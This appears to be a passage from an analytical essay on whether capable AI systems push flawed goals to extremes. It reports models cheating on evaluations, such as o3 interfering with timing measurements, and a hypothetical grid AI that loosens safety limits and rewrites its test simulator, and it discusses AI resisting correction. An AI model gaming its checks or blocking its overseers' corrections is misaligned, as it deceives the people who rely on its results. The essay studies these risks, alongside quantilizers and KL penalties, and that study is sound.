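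A rate below 1% is good evidence that developers can train a very capable model to complete ordinary tasks honestly, but weaker evidence about long and difficult tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. Rogero also cites a study in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. METR warned in 2025 that if obvious cheating disappeared, people would need to check whether cheating had only become harder to see.

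### From a workaround to an extreme outcome

Even frequent workarounds would not show that a system pushes outcomes to extremes. An AI that copies a hidden answer gets full marks and then has nothing more to gain. Many of METR's software tasks were pass-or-fail, and the rest had a maximum score. None rewarded an AI for using more and more of the world's resources.

Some of the research tasks did reward ever better results. In one, o3 had to write a fast program, and it interfered with the measurement so that the program appeared to take almost no time. The measured speed was extreme, but nothing outside the test changed. This shows how badly a score can misrepresent what it is meant to measure. We can't tell from it whether the same model would turn a factory or a planet into something nobody wanted if that raised its score.

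An AI might cheat out of habit or because it searches through possible futures for the one with the highest score, and we cannot tell which from the cheating alone. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores during the evaluations. It had probably learned to cheat in training, where reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, and carried the habit into similar tasks. A few words of instruction changed GPT-5's behaviour a lot, which is easier to explain as a habit that depends on context. The attack on Hugging Face required many steps towards a single end, which is more like planning, but its apparent purpose was still to pass a test.

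These systems also haven't shown the last stage of the happiness story, in which the AI prevents people from correcting it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, includes 25 cases that involved both overreach and deception. No agent in the collection took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine checks could have caught every incident.

A more direct test of edge instantiation would give an AI a goal that it can always advance further with more resources. The test would also include something people value that needs those same resources but isn't part of the goal. A coding test with a maximum score has neither feature.

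### Wrong goals or inconsistent mistakes?

A different kind of evidence concerns whether capable models pursue anything consistently enough to count as maximizers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model has high bias if it always picks the same wrong answer, as an AI with a wrong goal would, and high variance if it picks a different answer each time. Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance the model's incoherence. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety.

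The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also much more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer. With size, the networks improved faster at learning the right target than at heading towards it reliably.

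Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. If they are right, Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's examples are a poor guide to the most likely failures, because an AI that keeps changing course is unlikely to convert all available matter into one product.

But incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.05 of each. Incoherence rises from 25% to 50%, even though the larger model has less bias and less variance. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several answers to each question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. An AI can't average irreversible actions this way,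 but it may be able to correct its mistakes as it goes.

Hägele and colleagues emphasize that their tasks also had no serious flaw in the goal, since people want the correct answer to a science question. They divide bias into a model's failure to learn its training objective and the objective's failure to match what people intended. As models improve, the first kind of bias and the variance may both shrink towards zero, leaving the second kind. They therefore worry that in tasks with badly specified objectives, most failures would come from models consistently pursuing the wrong thing. The research task on which o3 cheated in every run had a badly specified objective, because its scoring program could give high marks to work that nobody wanted.

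## Must an AI that runs the world have complete values?

No existing AI decides how the whole world should go, so experiments can't yet show whether a world-optimizer would need complete values. The argument for complete values starts from the theorem that a maximizer pushes whatever its goal omits to a minimum. But Neth showed that this can be harmless, depending on what the goal omits. A stronger argument would show that a goal is safe for a very capable AI only if it contains a great deal of information about what people value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a proof of this kind.

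### How much information a safe goal needs

In their model, an outcome can be the whole course of future events that the AI observes, and a policy is a complete plan of action. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. People have a true reward, r*, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. They give the AI a proxy reward, r̂, before it learns how its environment works. The AI then learns this exactly and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the AI brought it about, and Marklund and colleagues call such goals consequentialist.

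They define a catastrophe by comparing an AI that knows nothing with an AI that knows its environment but has the wrong goal. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and achieve nothing, leaving the world about as good as it was. The "contemporary value" is the value of the best policy that anyone could choose without information.

Now suppose that a superintelligent robot seeks a high score from an untrained network that scores its camera images. It would do all it could to produce the highest-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. The "primordial value" is the value that people can expect from the best goal that is unrelated to what they care about. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two values.

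One example is an AI that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its goal is to have few outages and pass regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent AI could hardly do so much harm, because nobody would accept its changes to the software.

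Theorem 1 gives the least information that a safe goal can contain:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(V† ‖ b) / p.

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward. People must supply at least this many bits, whether they write code, label examples or compare pairs of outcomes. V† is the safety threshold. The baseline b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that an unrelated goal produces. The attainability p is the chance, before anyone knows the environment, that a fully informed AI could produce one exact outcome, taken for whichever outcome is easiest to produce. D is a divergence, which measures how far the threshold is from the baseline:

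D(V† ‖ b) = V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b)).

If the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.001 and the attainability is one in a billion, the divergence is 4.48 − 0.50, or about 4 bits. Dividing that by the attainability gives about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

Marklund and colleagues explain the division by p with a simplified case. Chance sorts all outcomes into a billion groups, and the AI will be able to reach only the outcomes in one group. People don't know which group this will be when they write the goal. To get a good result half the time, they need a goal that ranks a good outcome highest in about half the groups. If one outcome in a thousand is good, this takes about 4 bits per group. Knowing about one group doesn't help with any other, so the goal has to cover all of the billion groups, even though only one will matter.

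### Half a gigabyte or a billion terabytes?

The result depends much less on the baseline than on the attainability. The table keeps the threshold at 0.5 and the attainability at one in a billion.

| Baseline | Divergence in bits | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 4 megabytes |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 92 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 290 megabytes |
| 0.001 | 4.0 | 500 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | 9.0 | 1.1 gigabytes |
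| 10⁻³⁰ | 49 | 6.1 gigabytes |

A safe goal needs little information if an AI with an unrelated goal would do nearly as well as the threshold requires. Once that baseline is small, making it a thousand times smaller adds only about 5 bits to the divergence, whereas making the attainability a thousand times smaller multiplies the information required by a thousand.

Half a gigabyte is not much by the standards of AI training. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, and a trillion words of English take up about 6 terabytes, 12,000 times as much. Much of that text has nothing to do with what people value, but half a gigabyte is less than 0.01% of it. Direct human judgements are far scarcer. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so the 100,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' experiments provide at most 100,000 bits. Getting half a gigabyte from comparisons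 alone would take at least 4 billion of them.

Marklund and colleagues put the requirement much higher. They suggest that specifying one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might need a plan covering millions or billions of outcomes. That would be millions or billions of terabytes, more than anyone could supply.

But the divergence grows with the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, not with the length of an outcome's description. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough. For the divergence to reach a terabyte, the baseline probability of a safe outcome would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point. That is possible, since almost every random terabyte of data is noise that describes nothing anyone would want, but it means the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a separate outcome.

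### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others, so two futures that differ only in the position of one grain of sand are as unrelated in value as a thriving city and a desert. This can have absurd consequences. Suppose every outcome includes the results of 100 coin tosses that the AI can't influence. Then no exact outcome has an attainability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the theorem requires more than 10³⁰ bits, even though nobody cares how the coins land.

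Theorem 2 removes this problem by allowing a simple form of generalization. It divides the outcomes into cells so that all outcomes in a cell have the same value and the values of different cells are independent. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance that the AI can produce at least one outcome in a given cell. Futures that differ only in the coin tosses belong to one cell, so the tosses no longer matter.

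Marklund and colleagues still doubt that generalization solves the problem. They consider a deterministic environment in which every outcome in a cell is attainable under the same conditions. The cell is then no easier to reach than any single outcome in it, so the requirement stays as high as before.

This is the least favourable case for generalization. A broad cell, such as all the futures in which everyone is healthy, probably contains many outcomes that are attainable under different conditions. Suppose a cell contains a billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. There is then a 63% chance that the AI can reach at least one. If this holds for the most attainable cell, the requirement falls from 4 billion bits to about 6.

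Which case is closer to reality depends on how people's values divide up the possible futures, and no one has measured this. Theorem 2 also assumes that the AI knows which outcomes belong together, which is a large part of understanding what people value. It also rules out inferring anything about one cell from another. But someone who learns that people dislike burns can guess that they dislike broken bones. Marklund and colleagues leave this kind of partial generalization for future work.

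Both theorems also assume that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good. A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), gives three reasons why the present world does contain such information. People have already improved it, they continue to improve it, and they evolved to suit it, for example by relying on the oxygen it has. The assumption is more plausible for an AI powerful enough to rearrange the world, because it could reach many futures that people had no part in shaping. But even that AI would start in a world that contains a lot of evidence about what people want.

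Finally, the AI in the model has a fixed goal and perfect knowledge of its environment. The first paper also proves that an AI with suitably limited capability can do well with very little information about people's values. By contrast, developers today usually train a system and then deploy it with frozen parameters, and such a system isn't explicitly optimizing a goal when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might behave as if it were.

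### Learning values after deployment

Most of the 4 billion bits are needed only because the goal is fixed in advance. In the case with a billion groups, people have to supply information about all of them, though the AI will only be able to reach one. If the AI first found out which group it could reach and then asked people about that group, about 4 bits would be enough.

Marklund and colleagues suggest continual learning as a way to use this advantage. People could give feedback as they watch the AI act, and the AI could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn people's preferences from its surroundings. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's repeated corrections, this works only if people understand the options well enough to judge them and can still change the AI's goal.

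A more ambitious plan is to tell the AI where to find human values and let it work out the rest. The goal would then be complete without listing those values. But as Yudkowsky's heroin example on Arbital illustrates, the builders can get this instruction wrong too, and learning only brings the AI closer to the target they actually defined.

Uncertainty could protect people for a while. Suppose an AI is considering a plan to give everyone heroin. Under the target its builders defined, the plan scores 100 if human brains work one way and −1,000 if they work another, while a harmless plan scores 20 either way. If the AI thinks both possibilities are equally likely, the heroin plan has an expected score of −450, so the AI chooses the harmless one. Once it is about 93% sure of the first possibility, it prefers heroin. If the builders' definition really does favour heroin, the AI will come to prefer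 it as it learns how brains work.

Arbital considers two ways of making the protection last. The builders could choose a target that even a superintelligence can't become certain about. But if no evidence bears on the target, people's objections don't either, so the AI has no reason to stop when they shout at it. Alternatively, the AI could remain wary of a range of possible values broad enough to include something close to the true ones. Almost any plan might be terrible by some of these values, so the AI might never act. The builders would then be tempted to switch off its caution in cases that seemed safe, and the search could exploit any mistake in how they defined those cases.

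These objections show that learned values can be flawed in the same way as handwritten ones, but not that every mistake in the instruction would be disastrous. A wrong target can do about as little harm as a goal that gives one of the four goods half its proper weight. Arbital itself acknowledges that nobody has convincingly worked out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. The heroin example also requires people to define the target very badly and not correct it while the AI is still learning from them.

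### What language models already know

For years, researchers lacked even a plausible way to tell an AI where to find human values. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes an Arbital page saying that, as of 2017, critics had immediately refuted every formal proposal. Barnett argues that language models have since made much of this problem easier. He wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as reliably as an ordinary person. He expected that people would soon be able to use such judgments as an adequate "human value function".

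Barnett distinguishes this from merely understanding human values, since an AI that understands them might lie about them or stay silent. He argues that Yudkowsky, Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected it to be hard both to write down a function that matches human judgement and to get an AI to pursue it. If the first problem has turned out to be easier than they expected, he thinks they should be more optimistic about alignment overall. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about maximizing what people value. He thinks the complexity of value shows little more than that an AI must learn values instead of having them written in by hand.

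A year later, Barnett restated his argument in terms of behaviour. He wrote that many people working on AI safety around 2015 imagined an AI that would pursue a subtly flawed goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. This is a fair description of how they handle ordinary requests, though the cheating on difficult coding tasks is an exception.

The main reply is that an AI could know people's values without pursuing them. Barnett quotes a comparison from the institute's research agenda: people have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they haven't decided that contraception is abhorrent. Knowledge may also come more easily than good preferences. Training can correct false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but learning more about the world does not by itself improve an AI's preferences, since an AI with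 bad preferences can predict the world as well as any other.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't contradict Barnett, who left the second problem open. His argument weakens the claim that people can give an AI only a crude proxy, but it doesn't show that an AI trained on human text will adopt the values that text describes.

For a world-optimizer, the bigger difficulty is that a maximizer could find futures that its model of human values badly misjudges, as with adversarial examples. A model that judges outcomes as well as an ordinary person is right only about most of the outcomes that people ask about. It may therefore not meet Barnett's description of a solution to the first problem, which is a function that people could hypothetically connect to a generic maximizer to get a benevolent AI.

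Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand judgement better than a human's. He points out that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* located the missing information in the judgements an ordinary person would make. This is a plausible reading of the essay, but it doesn't make ordinary judgement safe to maximize. People's mistakes about strange futures do little harm now because nothing very powerful is searching for the futures they misjudge most.

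A current language model could discuss every item on Frankena's list of things that people value, from beauty to freedom, so a goal based on its judgements might well be complete. Completeness, once thought to be the obstacle, now looks easier to achieve than accuracy in the extreme cases that a maximizer would seek out.

### Rules about actions

An AI could also judge its actions directly instead of by their outcomes. Marklund and colleagues call such goals deontological, after ethical theories based on duties, and give the example of training an AI to imitate what people do. Their theorems don't cover such an AI. But people can only teach it actions they already know. If its goal were about outcomes, they could reward it for curing cancer without knowing how to do that themselves.

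The same moral concern can be expressed as a goal or as a rule. An AI whose goal is to minimize lying by people and machines would lie once to prevent five other lies, while an AI with a rule against lying would not. Neth points out that a utility function can be as complex as we like and can include concerns such as fairness and justice. In Marklund and colleagues' model, an outcome can be a whole history of observations, so a goal about outcomes could penalize any record of the AI telling a lie. But an AI with this goal would gain as much from falsifying the record as from telling the truth, much as the grid AI gained from rewriting its simulator.

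Adding rules to an incomplete goal about outcomes is a form of patching, like the 50-kilogram limit that failed to stop an AI from flooding the workplace. A world-optimizer would have many more indirect ways around its rules because its plans can involve everyone and everything.

Judging only actions removes the goal that makes those routes attractive. But if the AI searches for the action that a model of human approval rates highest, approval is a proxy too, and the search will favour actions that the model overrates. An AI that instead acts as a sensible person typically would in its position has no score to maximise.

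An AI that imitates human officials could, in principle, make every decision of a world government. Its choices would affect everything people care about, but like the officials, it wouldn't need a complete ranking of possible worlds. It would also copy many of their mistakes, and it might behave unpredictably in situations no official had ever faced. Most people who want a world-optimizer hope for something better. Still, the example shows that the need for complete values comes from combining unlimited scope with a search for the best outcome, not from scope alone.

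### Is completeness necessary or sufficient?

A complete goal doesn't guarantee a good outcome, as with the restaurant AI that sacrificed satisfaction to serve more meals. But Cross and colleagues show that an AI with a complete goal moves towards states in which nothing people care about could increase without something else decreasing. They also prove that such a goal can lead to the worst state of all only if there is a possible state from which every change improves one thing and worsens another. They consider this possible but not very natural. If the AI could simply destroy part of what people value, for instance, there would always be a state worse than the one it chose.

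Whether completeness is necessary depends on what people are trying to avoid. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues measure catastrophe on a scale between the value of the future without the AI, V∅, and the value of a simple future unrelated to people's preferences, V⊥. A result V is catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

They illustrate this with a city that a player has spent a long time building in the computer game Minecraft. If the AI replaced the city with random blocks, the result would be close to V⊥. An AI that knocked over a vase would do some harm but hardly move down the scale.

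In a simpler example on a grid, the future without the AI is worth about 7.8 and the unrelated future is worth zero. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from what people have already achieved, and 3.7 comes from the improvements they will make later. An AI that preserved the present state perfectly but stopped all further improvement would therefore be 47% of the way to a full catastrophe. This could happen if the AI's goal included everything people have built so far but left out their ability to change it.

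An AI's values could also omit something of minor importance, and the AI could still improve the world enough to make up for the loss. The result would be worse than the best possible future but better than a future without the AI. A world-optimizer therefore needs complete values to be sure of losing nothing people care about, but not necessarily to avoid a catastrophe.

Theorem 1 doesn't close this gap, because it is about the number of bits in a goal, not which values they describe. A goal could contain billions of bits about health and none about beauty. The theorem also doesn't imply that a goal with enough bits is safe. The omission theorem is about particular values, but it doesn't show that losing any one of them would be a disaster.

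The proofs therefore support a narrower claim than step 7 of the full argument, namely that it is unsafe to give a world-optimizer a fixed goal that omits something whose loss no other gain could make up for. People could respond by including every such thing in the goal, but they could also keep correcting the goal, as long as the AI lets them. Arbital's list of ways to avoid extreme outcomes leaves room for this, since it ends with finding "some other escape route". The AI would then never need complete values itself, because the people correcting it would have them.

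## Can a capable AI be kept from searching to the extremes?

An AI with an incomplete goal is much less dangerous if it doesn't pick the options that score highest. Some critics think an AI might show this restraint without being designed to, because intelligence doesn't require maximizing. Other researchers want to build the restraint in, with rules that limit how strongly an AI may favour a high score.

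### Do intelligent agents have to maximize?

The usual reason to expect a capable AI to maximize is that inconsistent choices are wasteful. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. If it starts with an apple, someone can trade it a cherry for the apple, then a banana for the cherry, then the same apple for the banana. The agent ends up where it started, but three pennies poorer. Coherence theorems generalize this example. Roughly, an agent that never wastes anything in this way chooses as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A very capable AI would presumably avoid such waste, so on this argument it would be a maximizer.

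The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replies that this conclusion has almost no content, because any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Take an agent, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a the action it might take next. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent maximizes U perfectly. A robot that only twitches also maximizes a function of this kind, but it is harmless. We therefore can't infer that an agent will seek extreme outcomes just because we can describe it as a maximizer. Its utility function must also be about outcomes in the world.

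*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) also disagrees with Shah. Such a force is easiest to see in an agent that already cares about some outcomes, because it loses things it wants when it trades in circles and so has a reason to become more consistent.

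Training probably pushes harder in the same direction. Developers reward AI systems for results, and an agent that wastes its money or energy gets worse results, so training tends to eliminate the waste. This is a good reason to expect AIs that pursue outcomes, but it depends on how people train them and doesn't follow from the theorems alone. Shah also expects people to build goal-directed agents, and the disagreement is over what supports that expectation.

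An AI can also plan well without gathering all the resources it can. Google Maps finds good routes and chess programs beat every human, all without trying to acquire more computers. But these programs consider only the roads or moves that their makers described to them. An AI that builds its own model of the world could discover that extra computers would help it win. Some ways of building AI could therefore plausibly produce the maximizer in step 3 of the full argument, but it does not follow from intelligence alone.

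### Would an AI try to fool its own judgement?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues that an AI can have strong goals without searching for the flaws in them. Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard or about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. At first both versions of the boy behave well. As the boy who cares about ratings gets smarter, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly better ratings to plans that involve the teacher, so he spends more time near the teacher and less time working. If he became superintelligent, he might find a strange sequence of scribbles that she would rate at ten million. The boy who cares about the work itself would not want the scribbles, because he can see that they involve no work.

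On this view, a goal has to withstand unlimited optimization only if the AI is looking for whatever gets the highest rating. Turner thinks learned values don't work that way. A person's liking for candy might consist of thousands of small influences on their decisions, such as a tendency to think of buying some when they are hungry. If a few of these disappeared, the person would still like candy, and there may be no single score in their brain that they could maximize. A clever agent can also predict how its own thinking will go. If it wants diamonds and expects that a certain kind of search would leave it fooled by a plan that produces none, it will avoid that search.

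This is a good description of how people plan. Someone in a bad mood who chooses between three research projects may reject the best one, but the mistake is unlikely to be a disaster, because nobody designed the projects to exploit that mood. The diamond-seeking agent that Turner sketches works similarly. It considers five changes to its current plan at a time and adopts the first one it expects to produce more diamonds. Turner admits that this sketch leaves a lot out.

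The argument explains how an AI could protect its values from its own mistakes, but not how people would be protected from mistakes in those values. If training gave an AI a concept of smiling that included molecular smiley faces, the AI would not regard making them as self-deception, because they would be exactly what it valued. Turner accepts that a superintelligence that cared mainly about paperclips and optimized the whole future would be deadly. If Turner is right, people still need to give an AI roughly correct values, but that is much easier than giving it values that remain correct for every plan anyone could imagine.

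### When good enough isn't a limit

Satisficing means accepting a result that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Arbital's *Mild optimization* uses the example of an AI whose job is to paint one car pink. People want it to paint the car and then stop.

One approach is to limit the goal, but this doesn't limit the effort the AI might spend on achieving it. Suppose, for example, that the AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing to the score. The AI can never be certain that it has succeeded, and a maximizer prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. It could paint spare cars, install cameras to check on them and post guards around them. It would even turn all the matter within reach into pink cars if that made success very slightly more likely.

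A better rule limits the search by letting the AI carry out any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. The AI can now paint the car in the ordinary way and stop, but it doesn't have to. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also qualifies, however extreme it is. The AI may even build a second AI that maximizes the chance of a pink car, since this would very probably get a car painted.

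Whether such an AI behaves sensibly depends on how it comes up with plans. If it thinks of ordinary plans first and stops at the first one that meets the threshold, it will probably just paint the car. If it ranks all the plans it can imagine and takes the top one, it is a maximizer, even though its plan also meets the threshold.

### Picking at random from the best actions

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer adds what satisficing lacks, which is a rule about where the options come from. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal. The method has four steps:

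1. Start with a trusted source of actions, such as the actions that people might take in the same situation, together with how likely each one is.
2. Rank the actions by their expected score on the AI's goal.
3. Keep only the top fraction q of the source's probability.
4. Choose one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its probability in the source.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* defines the cut-off more exactly.

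 The cut-off in that 2022 paper is the lowest score M that an action from the source exceeds with a probability of at most q:

M = inf{m : P(score > m) ≤ q}.

If q is 1, the AI imitates the source. As q approaches zero, the AI behaves more like a maximizer that can choose anything the source might do.

The point of the method is that it limits harm that nobody has thought of. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Let P(x) be the probability of action x in the source, Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(x) the harm it does, which can't be negative. Then Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q for every action, and therefore

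Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(x)c(x).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the source. If q is 0.01 and one in a million human actions would cause a disaster, then at most one in ten thousand of the quantilizer's actions would. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%, which is roughly what edge instantiation would lead us to expect. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to know which actions are disastrous.

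*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random apple is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has inspected any. But someone who searches the heap for the apple that scores highest on a flawed test could end up with the rotten one every time.

A smaller q brings higher scores but a weaker guarantee. The table assumes that scores in the source follow a normal distribution and that one action in a million is disastrous.

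| Fraction q | Average score, in standard deviations above the source's average | Highest possible risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 4.9 | No guarantee |

Each time q becomes ten times smaller, the possible risk becomes ten times larger, while the gain in score shrinks.

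According to MIRI, no method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If people don't know which actions are harmful, a method can provide this guarantee only if it never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as in the source, because that action might be the harmful one. Within this limit, the AI gets the highest expected score by raising the probability of the top-ranked actions as far as it can, as a quantilizer does.

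Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. A model that writes 100 answers and keeps the best can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely as it was in a single attempt. This limits the harm but doesn't ensure that the chosen answer is good. When Gao and colleagues studied best-of-n sampling in language models, the true reward still fell when n became large.

### Where the guarantee runs out

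The guarantee covers a single choice and becomes much weaker over many. A quantilizer with a one-in-ten-thousand risk of disaster per action has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster over 10,000 actions, compared with 1% for the people it imitates.

Harm that takes several steps is a bigger problem. If people would take each step of a disastrous ten-step plan 1% of the time, they would complete the plan about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If each step scores highest among the options at that point, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 always takes it, and so always completes the plan. It makes each step only 100 times more likely, which is within its limit, but it makes the whole plan 10²⁰ times more likely.

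Designers can restore the original guarantee by having the AI choose a complete ten-step plan from the top 1% of plans. But if that selection were spread evenly over the ten steps, the AI would be choosing from about the top 63% of actions at each step, which is hardly different from imitation.

A quantilizer is also of little use for tasks at which the trusted source almost never succeeds. Suppose people succeed at a task with probability s and cause a disaster with probability r. To have an even chance of success, the quantilizer needs a q of about 2s, so its risk of disaster could be as high as r/(2s). For painting a car, s is close to 1 and the risk stays tiny. If people would find a cure for cancer in one attempt in a billion and cause a disaster in one in a million, r/(2s) is 500, and a bound above 1 doesn't limit the risk. According to MIRI's summary, a quantilizer is unlikely to lower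 cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness, because that would be bizarre by the standards of its trusted source. But a radically new cure may also be bizarre by those standards.

The source itself must also cause little harm. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) assumes that people who write a goal may forget some possible failures but don't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. Carey argues that nobody can guarantee good performance without this assumption. For example, if human traders often break a certain law and the AI's goal rewards the profits without penalizing the crime, the quantilizer may break that law up to 1/q times as often as they do.

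MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Many small decisions may have huge effects in the distant future, some good and some bad. These effects may cancel out when people make the decisions, but the quantilizer's guarantee limits only the harms. If the harms from ordinary actions are already enormous, a limit of a hundred times that amount is little reassurance. *Quantilization*, a short reference page, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design people could build.

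### Penalties for straying from a trusted policy

Developers of language models already use a softer form of restraint. While they train a model to get higher rewards, they often penalize it for moving away from the behaviour it had before. Marklund and colleagues analyse an AI that chooses a probability distribution P over its possible policies to maximize

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

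P₀ is the starting distribution, and KL is the same distance measure that Gao and colleagues used. The number λ is the optimization pressure, and a higher λ makes the penalty matter less. The AI's best choice follows Cross and colleagues' formula for the strength of a search, with λ in place of k and the expected proxy reward as the score.

A made-up example shows why the pressure must be neither too low nor too high. It has 500,000 useful policies, whose proxy reward and true value are both 1; 500,000 useless policies, for which both are 0; and one disastrous policy, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true value of −100. All the policies are equally likely at the start.

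| Pressure λ | Chance of the disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.6% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 4% | −3.3 |
| 14 | 71% | −70 |
| 20 | 99.9% | −99.9 |

Marklund and colleagues prove that people can always benefit from gentle pressure, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits of information people can give about their values, some proxy with no more than that many bits, combined with some λ above zero, gives a better expected result than the best policy chosen without any information. The only substantial condition is that the policies that look equally good beforehand may differ in how good they really are. By contrast, under the assumptions of Theorem 1, an AI that maximized such a proxy without restraint would cause a catastrophe.

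Gentle pressure works because the true value at first changes by about λ times the covariance between the proxy and the true reward, which is positive if the proxy is even slightly informative. The disastrous policy hardly matters at that stage because it starts with so little probability.

The theorem is about the best choice of proxy and pressure, so a given proxy may not help, and the gain may be small. The theorem also doesn't help developers find the right λ. In the example, the best λ is a little above 4, but this depends on a policy that the developers don't know about. As they raise λ from 4 to 8, the average proxy reward keeps increasing, and they would notice the problem only if they measured the true value or saw one of the rare disasters. The same difficulty applies to early stopping, in which developers end training before the AI has learned to exploit its goal.

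The penalty also fails if the proxy sometimes makes enormous errors, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024. If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², errors above a million occur once in 10¹² actions. An AI that instead takes such actions 0.1% of the time raises its average score by at least about 1,000, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. If large errors were as rare as e^(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of about 1,000. Under the 1/t² distribution, the AI can get a huge reward while behaving as before 99.9% of the time, so people get almost no benefit from the optimization.

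If the overrated actions are harmful, people are much worse off, because the AI takes those actions a billion times as often as it did at the start. A KL penalty allows this because it limits an average over all actions. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 would take the harmful actions at most 100 times as often as the AI did at the start.

Both methods also need a trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where such distributions would come from, and in practice they usually come from a model that has learned to imitate people. Suppose people take a certain disastrous action once in a billion times. A model trained on a million examples can't distinguish that rate from one in a million, and may give the action the higher probability. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 could then take it once in 10,000 times, instead of the once in 10 million that people would expect from the guarantee. The imitator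 is least reliable in situations unlike any of its examples, where it has to treat many kinds of behaviour as possible. A strong optimizer may have a reason to bring about such situations, because the penalty restrains it less there.

### Aiming for an exact amount

In an aspiration-based design, the AI has to make the expected total of some quantity equal a chosen target, rather than make it as large as possible. Unlike in satisficing, overshooting the target is as much of a failure as falling short of it. For example, an AI that aims for a 95% chance of a pink car gains nothing by raising the chance to 99.99%.

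Suppose an AI goes to a market that sells apples in packs of three, and it can buy one pack or two. To average five apples, it buys two packs with a probability of two thirds and one pack with a probability of one third. If it takes a bus that arrives before the market closes only two thirds of the time, it can average anything from two to four apples. To average three, it must average 4.5 on the trips when it arrives before closing.

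The general method repeats this at every step. The AI picks one action that would bring it to the target or below and another that would bring it to the target or above. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target, then adjusts its target after seeing the result. If its model of the world is correct, this method achieves any target between the lowest and highest expected totals the AI could reach.

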